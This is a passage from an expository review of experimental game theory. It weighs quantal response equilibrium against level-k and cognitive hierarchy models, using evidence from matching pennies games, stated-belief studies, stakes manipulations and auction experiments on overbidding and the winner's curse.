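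| Row players who choose against their belief | 17% | none above level 0 |
| Column players who choose against their belief | 24% | none above level 0 |

Goeree and Holt had 25 people in each role, far too few to tell 83% from 89%. If the cognitive hierarchy model were exactly right, a typical experiment would need nearly 400 people in each role to favour it by 20 to 1 over the best-fitting QRE. Many other games are no better for telling the two models apart, since Rogers and colleagues found that both fitted about equally well in 12 of their 17 games.

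Noise could also enter through beliefs. Friedman's (2022) *Stochastic Equilibria* introduced noisy belief equilibrium, in which players best respond exactly, but to beliefs that vary at random around the truth. In matching pennies games like the lopsided one, this model allows the same outcomes as regular QRE, so even unlimited data on choices in that game could not show which model was right.

Other games can distinguish noisy beliefs from noisy choices. Players in a noisy belief equilibrium never take an action that repeated reasoning about best responses rules out. In the traveller's dilemma, they would all claim 180, even with the 5-cent penalty, but close to 80% of people claimed 300. Unbiased noise in beliefs therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

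### Recording which payoffs people look up

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, hid the payoffs of 18 games in boxes on a computer screen. Players could open the boxes one at a time, as often as they liked, and the computer recorded the order.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 75, 51 | 42, 27 |
| **Bottom** | 48, 80 | 89, 68 |

Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row should choose Top. Against Left, Top earns Row 75 points and Bottom earns 48. But against an opponent who chooses at random, Bottom earns Row 68.5 points on average and Top only 58.5. A level-1 Row player therefore chooses Bottom and needs to look only at Row's own four payoffs. A level-2 Row player has to open all four of Column's boxes to see that Column will choose Left, and then compare Row's two payoffs against Left. A player with the correct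 beliefs that QRE assumes also has to look at Column's payoffs.

In games of this form, 14% of the people with a dominant action failed to choose it, and 39% of their partners failed to choose the best reply. The first mistake lost players about 19 points on average, and the second about 16. QRE would need a λ three times as high for one role as for the other to explain such different error rates at similar stakes. Level-k models explain the difference because level-1 players always choose a dominant action when they have one, but do not foresee that a partner who has one will choose it too.

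The main group was 45 students at the University of Arizona, who played each game once without feedback. They chose the equilibrium action 86% of the time when it was dominant, 63% when finding it took two rounds of deleting dominated actions, and 11% when it took three. Random choice would have given 33% in the three-round games. Another 27 students who could see all the payoffs made about the same choices, so hiding the payoffs did not cause the mistakes.

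Lack of ability does not fully explain the results either. Twelve students who first learned some game theory and were paid for finding the equilibrium found it 100%, 96% and 88% of the time in the same three kinds of game. But they were a selected group, because more than half of the recruits for this treatment failed the entry test.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues then estimated how many of the 45 students followed each of nine decision rules. Based on choices alone, about half appeared to be level 2, a quarter level 1, and 18% followers of a rule that deletes dominated actions and treats the rest as equally likely. When they added the look-up records, this last group disappeared and levels 1 and 2 each made up about 45%. Only 2% appeared to follow the rule of best responding to what the other subjects actually did, which amounts to having correct beliefs.

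The students sometimes departed from their level's choice, which a pure level-k model does not allow. In games with two actions, those at levels 1 and 2 made that choice between 86% and 90% of the time. People whose choices fitted level 1 also opened their partner's boxes about eight times per game, although level-1 reasoning does not require the information inside.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of QRE. First, QRE was not among the nine rules. The closest was the correct-beliefs rule, an exact best response to what others did, errors included. Costa-Gomes and colleagues treated departures from that rule as purely random, regardless of how much payoff they lost. Second, level 2 and correct beliefs implied different choices for only one role in one game, so the evidence for level 2 over correct beliefs depends on the look-ups. People whose choices fitted level 2 made the necessary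 look-ups and most of the comparisons for that level in 85% of their games, but did so for the correct-beliefs rule in only 46%. However, a person who memorises the payoffs at the start could follow either rule without showing its look-up pattern. Costa-Gomes and Crawford later used the same method in their guessing games.

### Asking people what they expect

A more direct method is to ask people to estimate how likely each of their opponent's actions is, pay them for accuracy, and then check whether these beliefs are right and whether their choices follow from them. Level-k models predict that choices always follow from beliefs. QRE predicts that beliefs are right and that choices usually follow from them, with more exceptions when little money is at stake.

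In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three actions per player and state what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half the games, people did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. They also credited their opponents with more strategic reasoning in their stated beliefs than their choices implied.

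Neither model fully explains this result. An exact level-k player would have best responded to their beliefs every time. Random errors can explain many of the failures to do so, but not why the choices consistently reflect shallower reasoning than the beliefs. People may choose without first forming a belief, and think carefully about their opponent only when asked.

Other experiments have found the same kind of gap. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven in which people best responded to their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The lowest figure is from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, where the rate rose to 59% when people stated their beliefs before choosing. The highest is from games with two actions, in which a random choice would be a best response 50% of the time.

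Wolff and Folli suspected that people are often unsure what they believe. In each of 24 rounds, 55 people chose one of four boxes, trying to avoid the one that a participant in an earlier experiment had picked. Before each choice, they saw between 0 and 360 choices from that experiment. Players best responded to their stated beliefs about 68% of the time, and seeing more choices did not raise that rate.

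To explain this, Wolff and Folli assume that people draw a new estimate each time they need a belief. A person who is unsure may draw one estimate when choosing and a different one when answering the question. Information that contradicts a person's first impression can make them less sure, which would explain why more information did not help. In a follow-up, people often gave different answers when asked for the same belief again after seven seconds. Less certain people were also less consistent, even after Wolff and Folli controlled for how much each mistake would reduce their payoff. In logit QRE, by contrast, the rate of mistakes depends only on the differences in expected payoff.

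Some people may also use a shortcut to turn their beliefs into choices. Wolff (2023) identified players whose beliefs peaked in the middle of the available options, and quantal response does not readily explain the choices they made given those beliefs. The same pattern appeared in the 11–20 game, and a player's beliefs in one game helped predict their behaviour in the other.

### Measuring both kinds of noise in one experiment

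Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people for the same belief several times, in games that closely resemble the lopsided one. If every payoff in the lopsided game is reduced by 40 cents and then halved, Row gets 140 in Top-Left and every other payoff is 0 or 20. Their games have the same structure, with 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1 in place of 140. The version with 2 is equivalent to Goeree and Holt's 44-cent version. The payoffs were percentage chances of winning $10, to reduce the influence of risk aversion.

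The main treatment had 110 students from Columbia University and Barnard College, who kept the same role throughout and got no feedback. In the first stage, they only chose actions. In the second, they played each of the six games five more times against choices recorded in the first stage. Before each play, they stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's possible choices was.

A person's highest and lowest stated beliefs for the same game differed by an average of 25 percentage points for Row players and 21 for Column players. Learning does not explain this variation, since players got no feedback and average beliefs hardly changed over the session. Careless reporting does not fully explain it either, because a person's choices changed with their stated beliefs. For Column players, a belief one point higher went with a change of 0.4 to 1 percentage points in the chance of choosing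 an action, even when the belief was at least 30 points from the level at which both actions were equally good.

That last finding favours quantal response over exact best response. A player who best responds exactly switches actions only when their belief crosses the point of indifference, but these players became steadily more likely to choose an action as it became more attractive. Column players tended to choose the better action more often than the worse one in every range of beliefs, and they best responded to their stated beliefs 85% of the time overall.

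Row players chose the better action given their beliefs only 64% of the time, and for some beliefs most of them chose the worse one. In an earlier version of the paper, Friedman and Ward noted that for those beliefs the better action was also more likely to pay nothing. In the game with 80, for example, a Row player who expects Left 30% of the time should choose Top, which is worth 24 points on average against 14 for Bottom, but Top pays nothing 70% of the time. Friedman and Ward suggest that people value each additional chance of winning a little less than the one before, which is close to the explanation Goeree and colleagues gave for Ochs's games.

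Friedman and Ward compared the two sources of noise by predicting each person's choices in two ways. One used the person's median belief for each game and a fitted amount of noise in choices. The other used every belief the person stated and assumed the person always chose the best response to it. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual frequency of an action, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

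| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only in choices | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Noise only in beliefs | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Random choice | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The two did equally well for Row. The difference for Column comes from four players who almost always chose the worse action. Without them, the errors are 0.10 and 0.09. Researchers who fit QRE to choices alone therefore probably mistake some variation caused by changing beliefs for noisy choice.

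Beliefs were also wrong on average, contrary to QRE's assumption that they are correct. They moved in the right direction from game to game, but when Top-Left paid a lot, Column players expected Row to choose Top overwhelmingly, while Row's actual choices stayed much closer to an even split. A level-2 Column player, who expects a level-1 Row player, would make the same kind of error. Row players' beliefs were only slightly too close to 50%. An error in this direction would explain the choices of Goeree and Holt's Row players, but the error was much smaller than in the cognitive hierarchy model, where levels 1 and 2 believe Left has a 50% chance.

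### When the question changes the answer

Asking Row players for their beliefs may have made those beliefs more accurate. Row players chose the level-1 action less often after Friedman and Ward began asking. A control group of 54 students who played both stages without the questions showed no such change, so the questions evidently caused it, not the extra practice. Column players' choices hardly changed. Friedman and Ward think the questions drew Row players' attention to what Column might do. If so, Row players who face the game without prompting may misjudge Column more than the stated beliefs suggest.

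Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in repeated, lopsided matching pennies. Asking players to state their beliefs changed how they played only in the early rounds and only in the role with strongly unequal payoffs.

### Tracing how far people reason

Terri Kneeland (2015) found a way to measure how far people reason without asking them about their beliefs. In her ring games, player 1's payoff depends on what player 2 does, player 2's on player 3, player 3's on player 4, and player 4's on player 1. Player 4 has a dominant action. Kneeland then changed only player 4's payoffs, so that a different action became dominant. Each person played all four positions in both versions.

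Someone who understands only their own payoffs will change their choice as player 4 but not as player 3. To change it as player 3, they must see that player 4 will respond to the new payoffs. To change it as player 2, they must expect player 3 to see this too, and so on around the ring.

| Position in which the best choice changes | Steps of reasoning needed | People who reason at least this far |
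|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 1 | 93% |
| Player 3 | 2 | 71% |
| Player 2 | 3 | 44% |
| Player 1 | 4 | 22% |

The top two rows are evidence that people misjudge others. About 93% of people could spot a dominant action, but 22% could do so and did not act as if player 4 would spot one too.

Level-k models predict this stepwise decline. QRE also predicts a decline, because errors at each position weaken the effect of the change as it passes round the ring. But if everyone had the same λ, a person who failed to respond as player 3 would be just as likely as anyone else to respond as player 2. Level-k implies that this person would respond in neither position, so the test compares each person's choices across positions. Kneeland's design cannot show why people stop reasoning. They may be unable to go further, or they may doubt that others have. She also assumes in her estimates that people ignore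 payoff changes beyond their depth of reasoning.

Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski (2014) collected people's reasoning in their own words as they played the guessing game in teams of two. Each person sent their teammate a suggested number and a message explaining it, and then both entered a final number. The computer used one of the two final numbers at random as the team's guess, which gave each person a reason to explain their thinking clearly and persuasively. Assistants then independently classified the messages by level.

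Level-k predicts that messages will start from a rough guess about what others will do and take a step or two from there, while QRE predicts that they will describe how people's guesses will spread out once everyone allows for everyone else's errors. Many messages fit the level-k description, and their starting points averaged close to 50, as the usual assumption about level 0 implies. But around a third of the participants did not reason strategically, which is more than level-k researchers usually assume.

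Written explanations may be biased toward level-k models, though, because "They will say 33, so I say 22" is easier to write down than a vague sense that others will make mistakes. Crawford and colleagues, who favour level-k models, raise a similar concern about the sayings and stories they collect as informal evidence. Writing to persuade a partner may also lead people to think harder than they would alone.

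### What would separate the errors further

These experiments give good evidence that people both misjudge others and choose noisily. People choose against their own stated beliefs between 11% and 48% of the time, and do so less often when the better option has a larger payoff advantage, which contradicts exact best response. Many also underestimate how much others think, or overestimate how predictably others will play, which contradicts correct beliefs. The standard forms of both models leave out a third source of error, unstable beliefs. It is less clear how much each source contributes in ordinary play, when players aren't asked to state their beliefs.

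A further test could remove mistaken beliefs from the lopsided game, leaving noisy choice as the source of error. Suppose Row players face the recorded choices of ten earlier Column players, and the experimenter tells them that one of the ten chose Left. Top is then worth 68 cents on average and Bottom 76. An exact player who had chosen Top only because of a mistaken belief would now switch to Bottom. A noisy player with the λ of 0.043 fitted to Goeree and Holt's data would still choose Top 41% of the time. Auction researchers have used the same idea by having bidders bid against their own past bids.

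The experimenter could then offer the same people 68 cents or 76 cents for certain. Logit QRE with the same λ again predicts that 41% will take the smaller amount, because the expected payoffs have not changed. Friedman and Ward use a similar comparison to warn that a model fitted to one game may predict far too many errors in a simpler one. If people nearly always took the 76 cents but often chose Top when told about the ten Column players, they would be making mistakes when turning frequencies into payoffs. If they chose well in both tasks but went back to Top when they had to guess what Column would do, the problem would be their beliefs about Column. Each person would need to do all three tasks several times, to separate a lasting misjudgement from a belief that changes from one attempt to the next.

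## Do the estimated parameters hold across games, stakes and people?

In the lopsided matching pennies game, the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 89% Top using a mean number of steps, τ, taken from other games, while QRE gave 83% with its precision, λ, fitted to the 50 choices made in that game. If researchers must estimate a parameter afresh for each game, it can only describe what people did there. The models can predict new behavior only if λ, τ or a person's level stays roughly the same when the game, the stakes or the players change, or changes in a way researchers know in advance.

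### Multiplying every payoff

In the logit formula, multiplying every payoff in a game by c has the same effect as multiplying λ by c:

$$\Pr(A) = \frac{e^{\lambda c\, \pi_A}}{e^{\lambda c\, \pi_A} + e^{\lambda c\, \pi_B}}$$

If all of Goeree and Holt's payoffs had been ten times as large, QRE with the same λ would predict 56% Top and 13% Left, close to the Nash equilibrium. With payoffs a tenth as large, it would predict 62% and 49%, not far from random choice. Nash equilibrium and the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models predict no change, because multiplying the payoffs doesn't alter anyone's best response.

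Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this in 2000 with games much like the lopsided one. In their basic game, Row earned 9 units in Top-Left and 1 in Bottom-Right, Column earned 1 in each of the other two cells, and all other payoffs were zero. A second version quadrupled only Column's payoffs, and a third quadrupled both players' payoffs. The Nash equilibrium is 50% Top and 10% Left in all three. The QRE figures below use a λ of 1 per unit to show how large a change the model can require.

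| Payoffs | Top, QRE | Top, observed | Left, QRE | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89% | 64% | 31% | 24% |
| Column's × 4 | 69% | 63% | 18% | 24% |
| Everyone's × 4 | 74% | 59% | 13% | 26% |

Whatever λ is, the model predicts that Left becomes less common in both of the higher-stakes versions, but it did not. Top did fall when all payoffs rose, but only by five points, and McKelvey and his co-authors concluded that the data gave little support to the model's predictions about stakes.

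They also found that a QRE in which people have different values of λ fitted significantly better than one in which everyone shares the same value. Rogers and colleagues later built on this idea of letting λ vary between people. An estimated λ therefore depends partly on who took part, and may differ for another group playing the same game.

A different choice rule would remove the dependence on stakes. If the odds of choosing A over B depend on the ratio of their payoffs, as regular QRE allows, multiplying both payoffs by ten leaves the odds unchanged. But adding a constant to both can then change the odds a lot. Payoffs of 20 and 10 might give odds of 2 to 1, while 320 and 310 would give odds of barely more than 1 to 1. Goeree and Holt added 300 cents to every payoff in the Kreps game, which under this rule should have made choices nearly random. Instead, Column players' choices hardly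 changed, and the share of Row players choosing Top rose from 68% to 84%.

### Forty times the stakes

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2023), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, ran a larger test that varied the stakes but kept the payoffs shown on screen the same. They recruited more than 1,700 people online, and each played a single four-action game once. Points were percentage chances of winning a larger prize instead of $2. The larger prize was $2.50 for some people and $22 for others, so the extra money at stake was either $0.50 or $20, a 40-fold difference.

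One game takes two steps of reasoning to solve and the other takes three. In both, each action above the dominated ones belongs to one level, and the highest level shown corresponds to the Nash equilibrium action. The table covers the groups in which both sides had the same stakes. The last two columns give the τ and λ that best fit these frequencies. λ is per point, and expected payoffs are calculated from the choices people made.

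| Game and stakes | Dominated actions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | τ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, low | 28% | 40% | 32% | – | 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Two steps, high | 15% | 28% | 57% | – | 1.6 | 0.072 |
| Three steps, low | 11% | 43% | 32% | 14% | 0.8 | 0.042 |
| Three steps, high | 6% | 30% | 48% | 15% | 1.3 | 0.057 |

People became more precise when more money was at stake, as QRE predicts, but by far less than the logit formula requires. The value of λ per point roughly doubled in the two-step game and rose by about a third in the other. If λ were constant in money, its value per point would have risen 40-fold, and practically everyone with high stakes would have chosen the equilibrium action in the two-step game, but only 57% did.

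The level models do no better, since they predict that stakes have no effect. A τ estimated from the low-stakes groups would badly underpredict how far people reasoned in the high-stakes groups. In the three-step game, higher stakes moved people from level 1 to level 2, but hardly anyone moved on to the equilibrium action.

Higher stakes seem to reduce errors both in people's beliefs about their opponents and in their responses to those beliefs. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also asked people what they expected their opponents to do. People best responded to their own stated beliefs 40–50% of the time with low stakes and 60–70% with high stakes. With high stakes, they also took over 40% longer to decide, and their beliefs were more accurate on most measures. Some people faced opponents whose stakes differed from their own, and the opponent's stakes affected choices much less than the player's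 own. The experiment had only two stake levels, and the researchers warn against extending the results to very large sums, which have made people perform worse in some tests of memory and reasoning.

### Reasoning that depends on costs and benefits

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, built a model in which stakes affect how far people think. Players reason step by step, as in level-k. The k-th step has a cost c(k), which depends on the person's ability and the difficulty of the game, and a value v(k), which depends only on the payoffs. A player stops at the first k for which

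$$c(k) \le v(k) \quad \text{and} \quad c(k+1) > v(k+1)$$

Players consider only the next step of reasoning, because they can't know what they have not yet thought about. A player may therefore stop at the third step if the fourth is difficult, even if completing the fourth would let them understand the whole game.

The stopping point limits how far a player reasons, but the player's choice also depends on how far they expect the opponent to reason. Someone who can reason four steps but expects an opponent to stop at one will choose the level-2 action. A player who thinks the opponent is more sophisticated cannot work out what that opponent will do and plays at their own limit. The model therefore separates what people can work out from what they think others will work out, which an estimated level does not.

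A more specific version of the model values the next step of reasoning at the most a player could gain by switching from the action reached so far. In the lopsided game, a Row player who has reached Top could gain at most 40 cents by switching to Bottom, while one who has reached Bottom could gain 280 cents by switching to Top. If people take another step for 280 cents but not for 40, Row players stop at Top. In the version where Top-Left pays 44 cents, the possible gain is 40 cents from Top but only 4 from Bottom, so they tend to stop at Bottom. The own-payoff effect then comes from where people stop reasoning, with no noise in their choices.

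Alaoui and Penta used this version to test whether one parameter can carry over between games. They assumed two types of player, one of which finds reasoning harder, and set that type's share at 32% to fit the 320-cent game. The model then gives 83% Top and 16% Left in that game, compared with 96% and 16% in the experiment. With the same share, it predicts 0% Top and 84% Left in the 44-cent game, where the actual figures were 8% and 80%. Alaoui and Penta also applied the model to two coordination games from the same study, in which both players do best if they choose the same high-paying action. It predicts that 69% of pairs will do so in one version and 34% in the other, compared with 80% and 32% in the experiment.

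These are good results for one parameter. However, Alaoui and Penta knew the data when they chose the formula for the value of thinking. They also assumed that players start from each action equally often and know the true shares of the two types.

Alaoui and Penta tested the general idea in their own experiment with 120 students in Barcelona. They used the 11–20 game, with an added payment of 10 tokens for a tie. In some rounds they also raised the bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player from 20 tokens to 80 (€4, at five euro cents a token). They grouped the students either by subject (maths and science or humanities) or by whether they scored high or low on a test of logic and strategy.

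Students asked for less when the bonus was larger. The average request fell from 17.3 to 16.8 among maths and science students and high scorers when they played others with the same label, and from 16.9 to 15.6 among humanities students and low scorers. The most common requests moved from those of levels 1 and 2 to those of levels 2 and 3.

The opponent's group affected requests less than the size of the bonus did. With the small bonus, the maths students and high scorers asked for an average of 17.7 tokens against the other group and 17.3 against their own. The model predicts this increase for players who think their opponents reason less, but the evidence for the difference is weak. The difference grew to 0.7 tokens when they faced a choice that someone in the other group had made against another member of that group. The humanities students and low scorers did not adjust to their opponents,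 and with the large bonus neither group clearly did.

Raising the bonus makes low requests more attractive even to someone who thinks no further, so it is not a clean test of deeper thinking. Suppose a student expects 10% of opponents to ask for 20 and 15% to ask for 18. Ignoring the bonus for ties, when the bonus is 20, asking for 19 earns 21 tokens on average and asking for 17 earns 20. When the bonus is 80, asking for 19 earns 27 and asking for 17 earns 29, so the student would switch from 19 to 17 without any change in beliefs. The four-action games avoid this problem because all the payoffs rose in proportion, so they provide better evidence that people think more when the stakes are higher.

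### Whether a person keeps the same level

If some games take more effort to think through than others, one person may be level 2 in an easy game and level 1 in a hard one. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested how consistent a person's level is across games. In their experiment, 116 students at Ohio State University played ten games without feedback, four from a new family of "undercutting" games and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person guessing games.

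In one undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by choosing 4 when the other chooses 5 or higher, or by choosing exactly one less than the other when the other chooses 4 or lower. The best choice against a random opponent is 4, so level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and higher levels pick 1, the Nash equilibrium choice. A single choice is therefore enough to identify a level.

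The table shows how often a person had the same level in two games, and how often this would happen if people drew a new level at random for each game. The last column gives the ratio of how often the ranking of two people reversed between games to how often it stayed the same. A ratio of 1 means that knowing who reasoned further in one game does not help predict who reasoned further in the other.

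| Games compared | Same level | Same level by chance | Reversals per unchanged ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% | 0.29 |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% | 0.89 |
| One family with the other | 27% | 29% | 1.10 |

Levels were fairly stable in the undercutting games, where 39% of students kept the same level in all four. Only 6% kept the same level across the six guessing games. A student's level in one family of games did not help predict their level in the other.

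Some of this instability may be measurement error, because the researchers had to infer a level from one choice. In the guessing games only 14% of guesses exactly matched a level's prediction, so most people's assigned levels depended on assumptions about errors. Combining all the games in each family should reduce this problem, but when Georganas and colleagues did this (last row of the table), the levels in the two families were still unrelated.

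In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's own data, 49% of guesses were exact matches. Their participants had to pass a test that asked for the best reply to various guesses by a partner, and for the partner's best reply to theirs. The Ohio students got shorter instructions and no test. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the test prompted level-k thinking, and that people have several rules of thumb and use whichever one a situation brings to mind.

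They also tried to predict levels from five short tests, covering general intelligence, memory, reading emotions from photographs of eyes, resisting a tempting wrong answer, and bidding for a company of unknown value. None predicted levels in both families of games. Students who were worse at reading emotions were more often at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games, but not in the guessing games. Only the test of resisting tempting answers predicted how much a student's choices would earn. But in a 2009 study of a single guessing game by Terence Burnham and colleagues, people who scored higher on a 20-minute intelligence test made guesses much closer to equilibrium.

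Each student also played against the people in the room with the highest and lowest total test scores. In the undercutting games, students chose higher-level actions against the top scorer than against the bottom one. Those who already chose the Nash action changed least. In the guessing games, the opponent made no difference, and neither the tests nor a student's level predicted who would adjust.

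Other researchers have found more stability, mostly among similar games. Stahl and Wilson estimated people's types from nine games and checked them against three more. 35 of 48 people passed this test of stability, which required only a 15% chance that a person had the same type. Juin-Kuan Chong and colleagues had people play 22 games, and a person's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in levels in the second half.

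### Whether the population is steadier

Supporters of level-k models can reply that a forecaster often doesn't need to know anyone's personal level. A shop that sets a price for thousands of customers needs to know how many reason one step and how many reason two, even if they are different people each week. Camerer and colleagues found that the cognitive hierarchy model lost little accuracy on most of their data when they used the same τ for different games. This would not help a negotiator trying to predict a particular rival from that rival's past behaviour in other settings.

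The undercutting games support the reply. In all four, 28% to 33% of students were level 1 and 5% to 10% were level 3. Among the same students in the guessing games, the level-1 share ranged from 37% to 71% and the level-0 share from 1% to 43%. The reply holds only if the mix of levels stays stable when individuals' levels do not, but the mix was stable only in the undercutting games, where individuals were also fairly stable.

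Some of the agreement between earlier studies may also come from the method used to classify players. A level-1 player expects a random opponent, so a mistake lowers their expected payoff only slightly, and the usual error model therefore classifies a wide range of choices as level 1. Georganas and colleagues point out that even randomly generated choices would typically be classified as level 1 more often than as any other type. Two studies can therefore both report mostly level-1 players even if their subjects reasoned differently.

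How much this matters depends on the game. In the lopsided game, the middle half of Camerer and colleagues' estimates of τ, from 0.98 to 2.21, gives predictions that Row chooses Top 81% to 95% of the time, so an error in τ hardly matters for Row. Even the τ of 0.7 from the low-stakes, two-step game gives 75%, much nearer to the observed 96% than the Nash prediction of 50%. For Column, the same three values of τ give predictions for Left ranging from 18% to 42%, while 16% of people chose it. The Nash prediction of 12.5% is more accurate than most of that range.

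## Auctions, games with successive moves, and coordination games

Most of the experiments so far used games that fit in a small payoff table. Economists more often apply game theory to auctions, games in which players take turns, and games in which people gain by coordinating. Nash equilibrium fails in different ways in these three classes, and so do the models meant to correct it.

### Overbidding with private values

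In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the prize and pays their bid. With private values, each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them but not to the others. If there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, each bids half their value in the Nash equilibrium. In experiments, people usually bid more than this.

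*Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) tested whether people overbid more when overbidding reduces their expected payoff less. Two bidders drew values from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 in one treatment, and from 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 in the other. Bids had to be whole numbers. The equilibrium bids are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in both treatments, but the losses from deviating differ. Against an equilibrium opponent, a bidder with a value of 6 in the first treatment should bid 3. Bidding 4 instead lowers the expected payoff by 0.25, while bidding 2 lowers it by only 0.08. For a value of 7 in the second treatment, the equilibrium bid is also 3, but overbidding by 1 loses 0.08 and underbidding by 1 loses 0.25.

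People overbid in both treatments, and more often in the second, as QRE predicts. But a tendency to make mistakes that lose little money doesn't explain overbidding well in the first treatment, because underbidding lost less there. Goeree and colleagues therefore added risk aversion, which leads people to bid more because they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. For example, against an equilibrium opponent, a bidder whose utility is the square root of money and who values the prize at 7 does best to bid 4 rather than 3. With one parameter for noise and one for risk aversion, the model closely matched the whole distribution of bids. A model in which people enjoy winning for its own sake fitted significantly worse.

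Level-k reasoning can't explain overbidding in the standard experiment. A level-1 bidder believes the opponent's bid is equally likely to be any amount, so a bid of b wins with probability proportional to b. A bidder with value v therefore maximises (v − b)b by bidding v/2, which is the equilibrium bid. Bidders at every higher level also bid v/2.

The two theories differ slightly when values are not quite uniform. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) reanalysed the data from Goeree and colleagues' auctions. Level 1 departs from the equilibrium bid only for a value of 12, where it bids 6 instead of 5. But level-1 bidders also expect to lose little by overbidding. With a value of 12, they expect to earn 3.00 from a bid of 6 and 2.88 from a bid of 7, whereas bids of 5 and 7 actually earn 6.42 and 5.00 against an equilibrium opponent. If people make logit errors around level-1 bids,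 they will therefore often overbid. This model had a log likelihood of −570, compared with −624 for QRE. However, Crawford and Iriberri deliberately left risk aversion out of the QRE, so they did not compare level-k with the version that Goeree and colleagues prefer.

Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, objects that level-k and equilibrium predict almost the same bids in these auctions, and he designed others in which their predictions differ widely. One is an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. Suppose values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 15. Against one opponent who bids at random, raising a bid by 1 costs 1 for certain and adds only 1/16 to the chance of winning a prize worth at most 15, so a level 1 player bids nothing. Level 2 players then bid 1 and level 3 players bid 2, whereas equilibrium bids rise to around half the highest value.

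Bids were far above the level-k predictions, and equilibrium predicted them better. When Rasooly let the levels vary freely, the best fit assigned bidders implausibly high levels of 30 to 35. Their fitted levels were also unrelated to their levels in a version of the 11–20 game, and they almost never mentioned step-by-step reasoning when he asked them to explain their bids. Allowing for risk aversion or cognitive hierarchy beliefs did not change the result.

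Gneezy (2005), in *Step-Level Reasoning and Bidding in Auctions*, also found that how well limited-reasoning models predict bids depends on the type of auction. Two people each named a whole number from 1 to 10, and the lower number won. When the winner received their own number times $10, equilibrium predicts a choice of 1 or 2. Only 15% chose 1. A cognitive hierarchy model with a τ of 3 predicts that 58% will choose 3, but 22% did. When the winner received the other person's number, the model predicted the choices well. In that version, 1 is at least as good as any other choice whatever the opponent does, so every level above 0 chooses it.

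### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. The classic example is companies bidding for the right to drill in an oil field. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the prize's value. Petroleum engineers first described this problem in 1971. In the Nash equilibrium, bidders lower their bids to allow for it. In experiments, inexperienced bidders don't lower their bids enough and often lose money, which is known as the winner's curse.

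Eyster and Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium in 2005 to explain this. Bidders in this model correctly predict how often others will make each bid, but they underestimate how closely those bids depend on the others' information. The model can't explain overbidding in private-value auctions, because other bidders' information doesn't affect what the prize is worth to each bidder.

Crawford and Iriberri explain the winner's curse with the same level-1 player used to explain behavior in other games. A level-1 bidder assumes that the others bid at random. Random bids would reveal nothing about the others' estimates, so the bidder does not take winning as a sign that its own estimate is too high and does not lower its bid. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a level-1 bidder bids what its own estimate suggests the prize is worth. A level-2 bidder expects level-1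 opponents to overbid and tends to bid less than the equilibrium amount.

Crawford and Iriberri fitted the level-k model to inexperienced bidders' choices in three common-value experiments and the private-value one. In three of the four data sets, between 59% and 65% of people were level 1. Among the common-value experiments, the model fitted better than cursed equilibrium in both second-price auctions and slightly worse in the first-price one. In the fourth data set, a second-price auction, only 21% were level 1 and 18% bid at random. Many people there bid more than their own estimates. Crawford and Iriberri suspect that these bidders knew they would not have to pay their own bid and overlooked the risk of winning at too high a price. That would be a misunderstanding of the rules, which limited reasoning about opponents doesn't explain.

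### Bidding against one's own earlier bids

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, tested whether mistaken beliefs about opponents cause the curse. In their second-price auction, two bidders each receive a private number from 0 to 10, and the prize is worth the higher of the two. The only symmetric equilibrium is to bid one's own number. Bidding less risks losing a prize worth more than its price, and if nobody bids less, bidding more only adds wins at prices at or above the prize's value. A level-1 bidder with number x instead bids the average value of the prize given x, which is (x² + x + 110)/22. This bid is 5 when x is 0, 6.4 when x is 5 and 10 when x is 10.

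Each person first played 11 auctions against other people, receiving each number from 0 to 10 once and getting no feedback. They then played 11 more against a computer that used their own earlier bids. People cannot reasonably think that their own bids were random, so if mistaken beliefs had caused them to overbid, they should have bid less against the computer.

Of 134 students, 62 overbid in most of the first 11 auctions. In the second part, 38 of these 62 still did, and only 13 switched to bidding their number or less. The median bids of those who continued to overbid did not fall. Showing students their earlier bids on the screen, as one treatment did, made no difference. Another treatment banned bids below one's own number, which removes the only reason to overbid, but overbids were about as high as before. Ivanov and colleagues concede that beliefs could still explain the results if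 people apply a fixed rule of thumb whatever the opponent does, or if they fail in every version to see how bids depend on numbers. Cursed equilibrium may also describe people who draw the wrong conclusions from winning, rather than people with wrong beliefs about bids.

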